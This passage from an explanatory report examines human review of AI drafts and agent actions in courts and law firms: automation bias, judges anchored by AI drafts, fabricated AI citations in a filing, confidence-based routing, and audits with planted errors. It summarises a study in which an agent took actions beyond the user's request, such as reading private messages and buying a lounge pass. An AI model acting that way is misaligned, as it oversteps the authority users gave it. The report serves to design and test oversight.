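Professional expertise doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from approving errors either. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors, and a draft counted as missed if the physician "sent" the reply without editing out the error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the physicians missed two-thirds of the four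 drafts on average. Each of the four got past at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected them all. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy.

Eighteen messages are hardly enough to exhaust a physician, so volume probably wasn't the main problem. The physicians were also qualified to spot the mistakes. But the summary doesn't describe a comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so we can't tell from the result how many errors the drafts caused and how many the physicians would have made anyway.

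People don't accept everything a machine writes, though. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system and found they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. The system had drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave them more to review. The study measured whether staff used a draft, not whether they caught its mistakes, so low use doesn't show that they reviewed the drafts carefully. But it does suggest people can get used to ignoring an AI's suggestions as well as to accepting them.

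### Does an AI draft predispose the judge?

Six civil judges in Los Angeles County have begun testing Learned Hand, software that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. The judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*.

Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects that seeing a draft before taking a position greatly influences the position a judge takes. An anonymous judge outside the pilot made a similar point, saying that the draft becomes judges' reference point even if they reject it. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*. A judge could check every citation and correct every factual error in a draft and still give too much weight to the argument it puts first.

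The court's spokesman replied that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with summaries, analysis and drafting, and that such help doesn't replace the judge's independent role. The maker of Learned Hand says that its software checks every sentence of a draft and links to the sources.

The court is right about who makes the decision, but its reply doesn't answer the objection that an AI draft can influence the judge who reviews it. Hochman had said that law clerks' drafts do the same, so the comparison with clerks partly supports him, though it also weakens the case for treating AI drafts as uniquely dangerous. The links to sources address a different problem, since a draft with perfect citations can still anchor the reader.

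Neither side cites a measurement of how often the drafts change rulings, and outsiders would struggle to measure this because the judges don't have to disclose when they use the software. The court could test the effect itself by having judges write down a tentative view before opening the draft in some cases, then comparing how often they agree with the draft in those cases and in the others.

### Urgent work and senior colleagues

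On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy case concerning Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained false citations generated by AI. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed them, and Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge nine days later.

Sullivan & Cromwell already had many of the safeguards that people usually recommend. In its letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), the firm explained that its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and firm policy requires them to check every citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion didn't follow the AI policy, and the firm's separate citation review didn't find the errors.

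PYMNTS's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge Over AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026) calls this a "secondary review". The firm's letter doesn't describe who carried out the review, how long they had or whether they opened the cases. So it is good evidence that a formal review process can fail, but weak evidence about how well a second, independent reviewer would do.

The letter lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion, and some of the mistakes appear to have been human. In one citation, the firm had to change the volume, the page and the year. A reviewer can't spot errors like these without looking up the case, because the wrong citation looks as plausible as the right one.

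Time pressure may have contributed, since the motion was urgent, but the firm didn't blame it. Software practitioners report that how closely they oversee agents depends on time pressure, trust, risk and the importance of the task (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises earlier interviews with 17 developers, who mostly spot-checked agents' work and relied on rules of thumb.

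Spot-checking is sensible when time is short and the reviewer picks the riskiest items. But the deadline that makes legal work urgent often makes it risky too. A filing due in 20 minutes leaves little time for review, and a mistake in it may be impossible to fix once the deadline passes.

Experiments on how rank affects the approval of agents' actions are lacking, but the risk is easy to see. If a partner tells an agent to file a document and a paralegal reviews the proposal, refusing it can feel like refusing the partner. The review screen may add to the pressure because it quotes the partner's instruction. As a precaution, firms could let the paralegal send a doubtful proposal to a lawyer other than the partner. They could also stop counting refusals as delays in the paralegal's performance figures.

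### Should a person review everything?

Some critics think that requiring human review can do harm. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't perform the oversight such policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the assumption that a reviewer will catch its mistakes, and the agency and the vendor can then blame the reviewer for any harm.

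The same could happen in a law firm. Suppose an agent gets 5% of deadlines wrong and the firm reassures clients that a lawyer approves every one. If the lawyer catches errors as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 43 of the 50 errors in 1,000 proposals will reach the calendar. The lawyer is professionally responsible for them, even if the firm's managers chose the agent and decided how many proposals the lawyer reviews. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the logs that many agents provide create a related problem, an "illusion of accountability".

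Green would require a government agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both. A private firm has no public to consult, but it could require the same evidence before it gives an agent write access.

His argument is strongest for systems that predict or judge, such as software that scores whether a defendant will reoffend, because the reviewer has no correct answer to compare with the score. A hearing date is easier to check because the reviewer can compare it with a signed order. But as the Sullivan & Cromwell filing shows, a source to check against only helps if the reviewer looks at it.

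Others would keep human approval but use it less often. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. During the work, it asks the user only about sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent saw what its commands had done and reversed the damage in eight. The file system was still holding back the other three harmful changes for the user to decide on.

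No real users took part in that test, so it doesn't show whether a person would have rejected the three. The three were also the hardest to recognise, because they looked like a normal part of the task. A reviewer at the end of a long session might have to find them among dozens of correct changes.

The best evidence for reviewing everything comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

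| How permission worked | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the person | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person set standing rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

The model reduced the number of prompts without improving participants' decisions. It removed only harmless actions, so these participants still saw every excessive action, with fewer distractions. Yet they were no better at refusing excessive actions than people who reviewed everything. The session had only 18 actions, though, so there was little fatigue to relieve.

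The group with standing rules did worst, mainly because of what people approved themselves rather than what the rules allowed automatically. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% for people who reviewed everything. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported similar control, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor guide to whether the review works. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with standing rules.

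Reviewing every action is therefore defensible when there are few actions, but even then people let through 40% of the excessive ones. For a lawyer with ten proposed deadline changes a day, the better response is to improve each review. A court with hundreds of routine entries also faces reviewer fatigue, so it needs to reduce the number of prompts. It shouldn't assume, though, that staff will use the time saved to check the rest more carefully.

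### Answering before seeing the proposal

Making the reviewer answer first is one way to reduce both automation bias and anchoring. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to require an independent judgment, or a response to a specific claim, before revealing the agent's recommendation. This is advice, not an experimental result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest studying steps that force people to think before they accept an answer.

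For a hearing date, the gate could show the reviewer the case and prompt them to type the date before it displays the agent's. If the two match, the reviewer approves the change. If not, they look again. It would be hard to do this by reflex, because the reviewer has not yet seen the agent's date when they type their own.

The reviewer has to be asked the right question. If the gate showed only the order of 2 March and asked what deadline it set, a careful reviewer would type 23 March, which matches the agent's date, and approve the error. If the gate instead asked "When is the answer due now?" and showed the docket, the reviewer would be led to the extension. The reviewer also repeats much of the agent's work, so the method suits deadlines and party names better than a 30-page draft. Before opening a draft ruling, a judge could write two sentences on the likely outcome.

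### Adding a second reviewer

Direct tests of a second reviewer for agents' proposals are lacking, but the physician study gives a rough idea of the benefit. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each bad draft. If two of them had checked a draft separately, both would have missed the error in at least 41% of the possible pairs. A single physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, so a second would help, but many errors would still get through. Even more would get through if the second physician relied on the first.

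Anthropic's test shows that a second check can add little when it looks for the same thing as the first. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943.

A second reviewer is more useful when their job differs from the first reviewer's. One person could compare a limitation date with the documents while the other calculates it from the statute without seeing the first answer. For a court filing, the second reviewer could look up the cases and leave the prose to the first. Sullivan & Cromwell's opponents also had a different job from the firm's reviewers, and a strong motive to find mistakes, which may be why they found errors that the firm's own process missed.

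### Asking for reasons

No direct test shows that requiring a reason for each approval reduces errors. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to explain every judgment in writing, and they still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Because everyone had to give reasons, the study can't show whether they would have done worse otherwise. They also wrote their explanations after deciding, when it is easy to justify an answer already given.

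It is harder for reviewers to skip the source when they have to enter a fact from it. A reviewer could write "looks correct" about any proposal, but would have to find the order to write "order of 11 March, 30 March deadline". The software can compare the answer with the docket and return the proposal if they don't match. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends measuring how often reviewers approve a proposal without opening the available evidence. If this happens on most deadline changes, the firm should first check how long the evidence takes to open. When opening an order takes three logins and a slow download, asking reviewers for another sentence of explanation won't get many more of them to read it.

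## How can a gate cope with volume, and how is it tested?

When an agent proposes more changes than people can carefully check, some have to go through without review. The organisation then needs a sensible way to choose which ones, and regular tests of whether it chose well. Several American courts already let software accept some filings and update dockets without review. Most of the figures about these courts come from the software's vendor, and the published accounts don't give an error rate for entries that nobody reviewed. The other evidence comes from research on confidence scores, two federal appeals about slow clerks, and standard sampling statistics.

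### Software that does a clerk's job

In many state courts, an electronic filing waits in a queue until a clerk accepts it or sends it back. Tarrant County, Texas, which includes Fort Worth, has given part of this work to software. Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a presentation to the state's Judicial Council, describes five programs that work in sequence:

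1. The first watches the queue and locks each new filing for automated review.
2. The next downloads the PDF and works out what kind of document it is.
3. Another compares the details the filer typed with those in the document.
4. A fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing.
5. The last updates the docket in the clerk's own system.

In the year to April 2024, the software handled 18,358 of the 93,593 filings in three of the county's courts, more than any person in the office did.

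Like an agent, this software reads a document, chooses an action and writes to the system of record. But it follows a fixed sequence, whereas the agent in the OmniaBench litigation task decided for itself what to look up and when. The technology is older than language-model agents. Court Tech Bulletin (2017) described a "Clerk Bot" from CSI, a company Tyler Technologies later bought, that entered a filing's details in about two minutes, versus seven for a person. Tyler's *Vision and Control* uses newer vocabulary, describing the system in Fulton County, Georgia, as a "rules-based model" with 27 "agent skills". These courts therefore provide good evidence about queues and staffing, but weaker evidence about how often a language model that plans its own work would make mistakes.

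The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* describes how an unnamed Texas court introduced the software for one type of case. At first it got about 60% right. Staff reviewed and corrected its decisions, the software learned from the court's data, and the figure rose to almost 95%. The court then extended it to other types of case.

The software also ran at weekends, so staff arrived on Monday to find two and a half days' worth of accepted filings waiting for them. Speeding up acceptance had moved the queue to the next step. Staff said they felt permanently behind, and the court limited the software to business hours. The court may well have been Tarrant County's, as the county joked in a presentation that its bots had to take weekends off so that the humans could catch up. Fulton County runs its system day and night, but Tyler reports that the time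 to accept a filing fell by only 8–12%.

The largest reported volume is in Palm Beach County, Florida, which automates more than 50,000 documents a month and has people review about half of them, according to Sal's *On the Docket* (2025). These are the vendor's figures, since Sal is in charge of AI automation at Tyler and used to be president of CSI. The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) confirms that the office uses AI to process court records but gives no numbers.

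### What does "95% accurate" mean?

The National Center for State Courts doesn't define accuracy in its account of the Texas court, and the result could differ greatly depending on whether the court counts correct fields or correct filings. If the software fills in ten fields per filing and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of filings will be completely right (0.95^10).

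It also isn't clear who judged whether the software's decisions were right. If the court counted a decision as right whenever staff left it unchanged, measured accuracy would rise as staff became less careful, even if the software stayed the same. Staff spent "less and less time" reviewing its output. The software may have improved, but to show this the court would have needed people to process a sample of filings without seeing the software's answers.

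The National Center for State Courts also says the software performs better than people, but doesn't give the human error rate. Its longer account, in *AI Readiness for the State Courts 2025* (2025), comes from an interview with the Texas courts' director of information services. That account repeats the comparison but omits the 95% figure.

Other figures don't measure accuracy. Tyler's 2024 presentation highlights that "only 1.19%" of the filings the software handled in the three Tarrant courts went back to the filer, but software that accepted every filing, good or bad, would have a return rate of zero. The rate also rose. Tyler Technologies' *Tyler's CSI Solution Demo* (2023) reports that the software had returned 7 of 12,240 filings by early November 2023. In the year to April 2024, which overlaps with that period, it returned 220 of 18,358. The filings may have got worse, or the county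 may have made the software stricter, but the totals don't show which.

"Fully processed" is also an ambiguous measure. According to Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale*, AI fully processes 90% of family and civil filings in Dallas County's district courts. The county expects to double its automated volume by adding the remaining docket codes, so the 90% may cover only the kinds of filing already in the programme. Either way, the figure measures how much work the software does without help, not how well it does that work.

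Tyler Technologies' *Automated Court Document Processing Solutions* advertises "zero mistakes". Sal's own article mentions a county with 85% accuracy on simple filings, which is more believable. A court that buys such a system should ask how many filings the software accepted without review, how many of those someone later checked against the document, and how many were wrong.

### Choosing what to send to a person

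Sal sorts filings by volume and complexity, which is reasonable for deciding what to automate first but a poor way to decide what to leave unreviewed. His simple, low-volume filings include change-of-address notices and lawyer withdrawal notices. If the software gets an address wrong, the court may send a hearing notice to the wrong place, and someone may miss the hearing and lose the case.

Consequence should therefore come first, followed by document type and then confidence:

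```
route(proposal):
    if the action is on the always-review list:
        send to a person
    else if this document type has not passed its tests:
        send to a person
    else if confidence < threshold for this type:
        send to a person
    else:
        commit, log, and add to the pool for random audits
```

The order prevents a high confidence score from overriding the seriousness of an action. An agent may be 99.9% sure that it should unseal a file, but a person still has to decide.

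Charlotte County, Florida, already uses a system that sends any questionable filing to staff and learns from their changes, according to Smart Cities Connect. This works only if the software can identify which filings are questionable.

A gate needs confidence scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Scores can fail to do this even if they are *calibrated*, meaning that the stated chance matches how often the event happens. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every morning is calibrated, but nobody could use the forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella.

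Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found this problem in a small language model that answered 10,705 questions, about 80% of them correctly. The model's ratings of its own answers were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, although they looked well calibrated because they were off by an average of only seven percentage points. The model used only eight different scores, and with a threshold of 0.5 nearly every wrong answer passed.

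A separate classifier, trained on the model's internal state and on graded answers, did much better. With the same threshold, 95% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 76% of all the right answers. But nearly all the questions came with a passage containing the answer. On the 164 that didn't, the classifier did no better than asking the model to judge its own answer in a second step.

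Other researchers have had better results with a model's own ratings. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared several kinds of confidence score across seven models that marked students' answers and found self-reported confidence the best calibrated. Even so, only 11–20% of the marks qualified for automation when the researchers allowed a 5% error rate. A court with similar results would have to review at least four-fifths of its filings.

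An agent's confidence score is also least reliable in the cases where a gate most depends on it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search made agents overconfident. An agent that searched a docket and missed an order might be more confident in a wrong deadline than if it hadn't searched. That experiment didn't involve dockets, but a firm should test for the effect before relying on an agent's score.

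The remedy is to set the threshold using documents with known answers. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a method for financial documents that would also work for filings. The operator chooses an acceptable error rate and a set of these documents that nobody used to train the system. Software then looks for a threshold that keeps errors among the accepted fields within that rate, with an allowance for chance. Everything below the threshold goes to a person. The result holds only while new documents resemble the test documents, so a threshold set on typed motions may fail on handwritten ones.

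Each important field needs its own error limit. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues that a good overall score must not make up for failures in critical fields. If software fills in 10,000 fields and gets 99% right, the 100 errors might be harmless mistakes in descriptions, or they might all be wrong hearing dates.

The arithmetic behind impressive routing results also needs checking. *Beyond Logprobs*, a June 2026 study of data extraction from business documents, reports that sending the least certain 20% of fields to people raised the accuracy of the rest from 73.3% to 99.1%. Those figures can't describe the same set of fields. If 267 of every 1,000 fields are wrong, sending 200 to people leaves at least 67 errors among the other 800, so their accuracy can't exceed 92%. The method may still be good, but a court couldn't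 use those figures to plan its staffing.

### How many reviewers does a court need?

The Palm Beach figures imply about 25,000 human reviews a month. At one minute each, that is about 417 hours, or the work of two or three full-time staff. The county doesn't say how long its reviews take, and the total depends heavily on the time allowed:

| Time per review | Hours a month | Full-time staff, at 160 hours each |
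|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 417 | 2.6 |
| 2.15 minutes, Tyler's average for a Texas clerk to process an envelope of filings | 896 | 5.6 |
| 5 minutes, to open the source and check the docket | 2,083 | 13 |

Sending people fewer proposals saves as much time as shortening the reviews, without making each review worse, provided that the routing is sound. If reviewers worked at the pace of the volunteers who saw only a plain prompt, total review time would fall to 113 hours, but those volunteers approved more than half of the bad proposals.

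Staffing for the average month isn't enough either. About 1,200 proposals would arrive each working day, so staff who can review 1,250 a day have room for only 50 extra. If the review system is down for two days, they would need 48 working days to clear the backlog of 2,400 proposals. A court should therefore keep some capacity in reserve or decide in advance which proposals can wait.

The volume is also rising. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI became widely available. Law360 reported that in New Jersey's federal court, filings by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, rose more than 80% between 2024 and the first 11 months of 2026. A Washington state judge told Law360 that a litigant who might once have filed one or two motions can now file "10 motions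 in 20 minutes".

It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates that more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, show signs of AI drafting, but one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of them depending on its settings. Clerks have to process the extra filings whether or not AI wrote them.

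### When the public has to wait

Delay caused by review can be unlawful. Courthouse News Service, which reports on civil lawsuits, has sued courts across the United States for withholding new complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) until a clerk has reviewed them. Both cases below concerned a review gate in a court, though neither involved AI.

Idaho's courts used Odyssey, the same system as Alameda County, with a setting that kept each complaint private until a clerk accepted it. The review took five minutes, but more than 40% of complaints didn't become public until at least the next day because clerks were busy with other work. In Kootenai County in April 2021, 98% took two days or more. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Courthouse News Service v. Omundson* that the policy violated the First Amendment (opinion by McKeown,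 2026).

Idaho argued that it needed the review to catch clerical errors, avoid confusing the public and protect confidential information. The court answered that clerks could still do all their checks after the public had access. Odyssey has a free setting that accepts every complaint immediately and a $108,000-a-year queue where the press can read complaints that a clerk hasn't yet accepted.

Vermont's courts lost a similar case in the Second Circuit, *Courthouse News Service v. Corsones* (2025). Clerks there released 54.8% of 4,156 complaints on the day of filing, but 11.4% took four days or more. The same-day share was 3.8% in Essex County and 81.6% in Windham County. The judges took that gap as a sign that some of the delay came from how counties organised the work. When Vermont moved part of the review to one central team, the share released within one business day rose from about 77%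 to 95%.

The two appeals courts differed over confidential information. The Ninth Circuit emphasised that filers have a duty to protect it, while the Second Circuit took the risk more seriously. Vermont's clerks had found confidential material in only two complaints, but had rejected 138 filings of all types for containing it, and a single leaked bank account number can ruin someone. The Second Circuit therefore struck down an order that banned all review before release, and left Vermont free to design a faster check.

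A court that uses an agent should separate the checks that must come before release from those that can come later, such as checking for a missing signature. Software could scan each new complaint for account numbers and hold only those that appear to contain them for a clerk to review. That would fit the Second Circuit's reasoning well, though a long hold might still fail a legal challenge in the Ninth. The gate should also record when each filing arrived, because under Idaho's rules the filing date is the date of submission, however long the clerk takes.

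These rulings cover new civil complaints. They don't give the public a right to see an agent's unapproved docket entries, and they don't apply to a law firm's private files.

### Auditing what nobody reviewed

An agent can make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. If a court redesigns a form and the agent keeps reading the wrong box, every entry will look normal. *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings* (Butler, 2026) quotes a Thomson Reuters executive who considers silent failure the biggest challenge with such systems. Palm Beach tested for weeks or months before going live, but such tests can't catch errors caused by a later change to a form.

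The most direct safeguard is to pick committed entries at random and have someone check them against the source. The auditor should work out the right entry before seeing the agent's, just as reviewers type in hearing dates before seeing the agent's. The sample must be random because checking only low-confidence entries would not show how often high-confidence entries are wrong.

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 entries can't conclude that there are none, but can be fairly confident, at the usual 95% level, that the true error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of all entries were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of entries checked.

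| Entries checked, with no errors | Error rate could still be as high as | Possible errors in 25,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 2,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 250 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 |

The first row comes from a real audit. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked a random sample of 24 items that an AI had processed from clinical trial documents and agreed with all of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of one in nine. The experts also checked the 40 items with the lowest confidence and agreed with 35.

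Checking 300 entries a month at five minutes each takes 25 hours, far less than reviewing everything. But if only 1% of entries are dispositions (case outcomes), the sample will contain about three of them, too few to judge how accurate those entries are. A court should draw a separate sample for each important type of entry. It should also spread the sample across cases and law firms, because 300 entries copied from one badly scanned batch are closer to a single test than to 300 independent ones.

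Auditors make mistakes too. If they catch only 70% of errors, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.4%, not 1%.

The entries that people reviewed also need auditing. Suppose the entries for half of 50,000 documents are accepted without review and 0.5% of them are wrong, which makes 125 errors. Reviewers check the harder half, where 8% of the proposed entries are wrong. If they catch 80% of those errors, 400 remain. In this invented example, the reviewed half has more than three times as many errors as the unreviewed half.

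### Planting errors

An organisation can use random audits to measure how often the record is wrong. It can also plant mistakes to test how well its reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers.

A court or firm should test reviewers on a copy of its system that has no connection to the live record, email or the e-filing portal, so that nobody can act on a fake order recalling a warrant if a reviewer misses it. The copy should look like the real queue, and the planted errors should resemble ones the agent makes, such as a genuine order that a later order has replaced, or the right date in the wrong case.

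In a hypothetical test, a firm mixes 50 bad proposals with 950 sound ones and spreads them over several weeks. The reviewers refuse 40 of the bad proposals and approve the other 10, so the unsafe approval rate is 20%. They approve 855 of the sound ones, so the legitimate approval rate is 90%. The firm needs both rates because a reviewer who refused everything would have an unsafe approval rate of 0% but would also block every sound proposal.

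Fifty errors are too few for a precise answer. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%. This comes from the Wilson formula, where p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number planted (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to 74–85%. Dividing a small test into categories makes the interval for each category much wider. If ten of the 50 errors were replaced orders and the reviewers caught eight, the true catch rate for replaced orders could be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

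The result also probably overstates how well reviewers would do in live work, where perhaps one proposal in 50 or fewer would be bad, compared with one in 20 in this test, and reviewers would probably be less alert. Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not which proposals are part of one. If the results affect their pay, reviewers may start refusing anything unusual, so managers should use the results to improve the queue and the screen before blaming individuals.

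Lonkar recommends recording four outcomes for each review: the reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, changed something that was right, or passed an unclear case to someone else. The last outcome should be counted separately because a reviewer may have excellent approval rates while leaving half the queue for a senior lawyer to review.

### Learning from later corrections

Courts and firms can test a gate using evidence they already have, such as the mistakes people find afterwards. A federal clerk who corrects a docket adds a notice to it, and a lawyer who receives the wrong hearing date will usually phone. Each correction should link to the original proposal, so the organisation can see whether a person approved it and what was on their screen.

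Counting reported corrections underestimates errors, because people can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. A random audit can help estimate how many are missed. If auditors find 20 errors and other people had already reported five of them, people probably report about a quarter of all errors. Thirty reports in a month would then suggest around 120 errors. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, but it's better than treating 30 as the total.

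Corrections may fall because fewer people are looking for mistakes, not because there are fewer mistakes. This is a particular risk if the court has just reassigned the staff who used to notice them, as Palm Beach did with clerks who had processed documents.

### When to loosen or tighten the gate

The organisation should exempt a type of action from review only if agents have a good record with that type, because a good record with address changes is no evidence about dispositions. It should set the acceptable error rate and the sample size before it sees any results. Otherwise, it's easy to stop checking after a week that had few errors by chance.

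| What happens | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| The agent starts handling a new type of action or document | A person reviews every proposal |
| A large enough blind audit of the agent's original proposals puts the error rate below the limit | That type goes through without review, with random audits |
| A later audit puts the error rate above the limit | Review of that type resumes |
| One serious error occurs, such as a wrong disposition | Review resumes the same day, and staff check similar recent entries |
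| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | No new types go to them until a retest shows improvement |
| Proposals wait longer than their time limit | The most urgent go first, and managers add reviewers |
| The model, the connector or a court form changes | Tests start again for every type it affects |

It should be much easier to tighten the gate than to loosen it. Restoring review for a week takes some staff time, so one bad error is enough reason to do it. Removing review requires strong evidence, and the cost rule can show how much evidence is needed.

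With the invented costs used earlier, reviewing a task stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 6% of proposals are wrong, and about 50 checks with no errors would support a rate that low. For deadlines, the error rate would have to be below one in 7,000, which would take 21,000 checks with no errors. A firm with ten deadline changes a day would need more than eight years to collect them, and the agent's model would have changed many times by then, so the firm should keep reviewing deadlines.

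Dallas County expanded its use of AI in stages, according to Tyler Technologies' *How Dallas County Scaled AI Without Sacrificing Oversight*. It began with lower-risk filings whose rules clerks understood well, and the clerks checked the output before the county added more. Tyler doesn't give the error rate the county required before each expansion, which is the figure another court would most want to copy.

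A model update is a reason to retest, even if the vendor promises an improvement. The firm can run the new model on several hundred old cases with known answers, without giving it write access, and compare the results with the old model's. The average can mislead, because a new model might get 97% right where the old one got 95% but fail on sealed filings that the old one handled correctly. In that case, the firm shouldn't use it on sealed filings. Someone should look at every case that only the new model gets wrong.

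The confidence threshold also needs resetting, because a score of 0.9 from the new model may mean something different. Clean audits of the old model no longer count towards an exemption, so the higher-risk types go back to full review until the new model has its own record of clean audits. This temporarily adds work, so a court should schedule updates for a quiet week. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of any change so that the court knows to retest.
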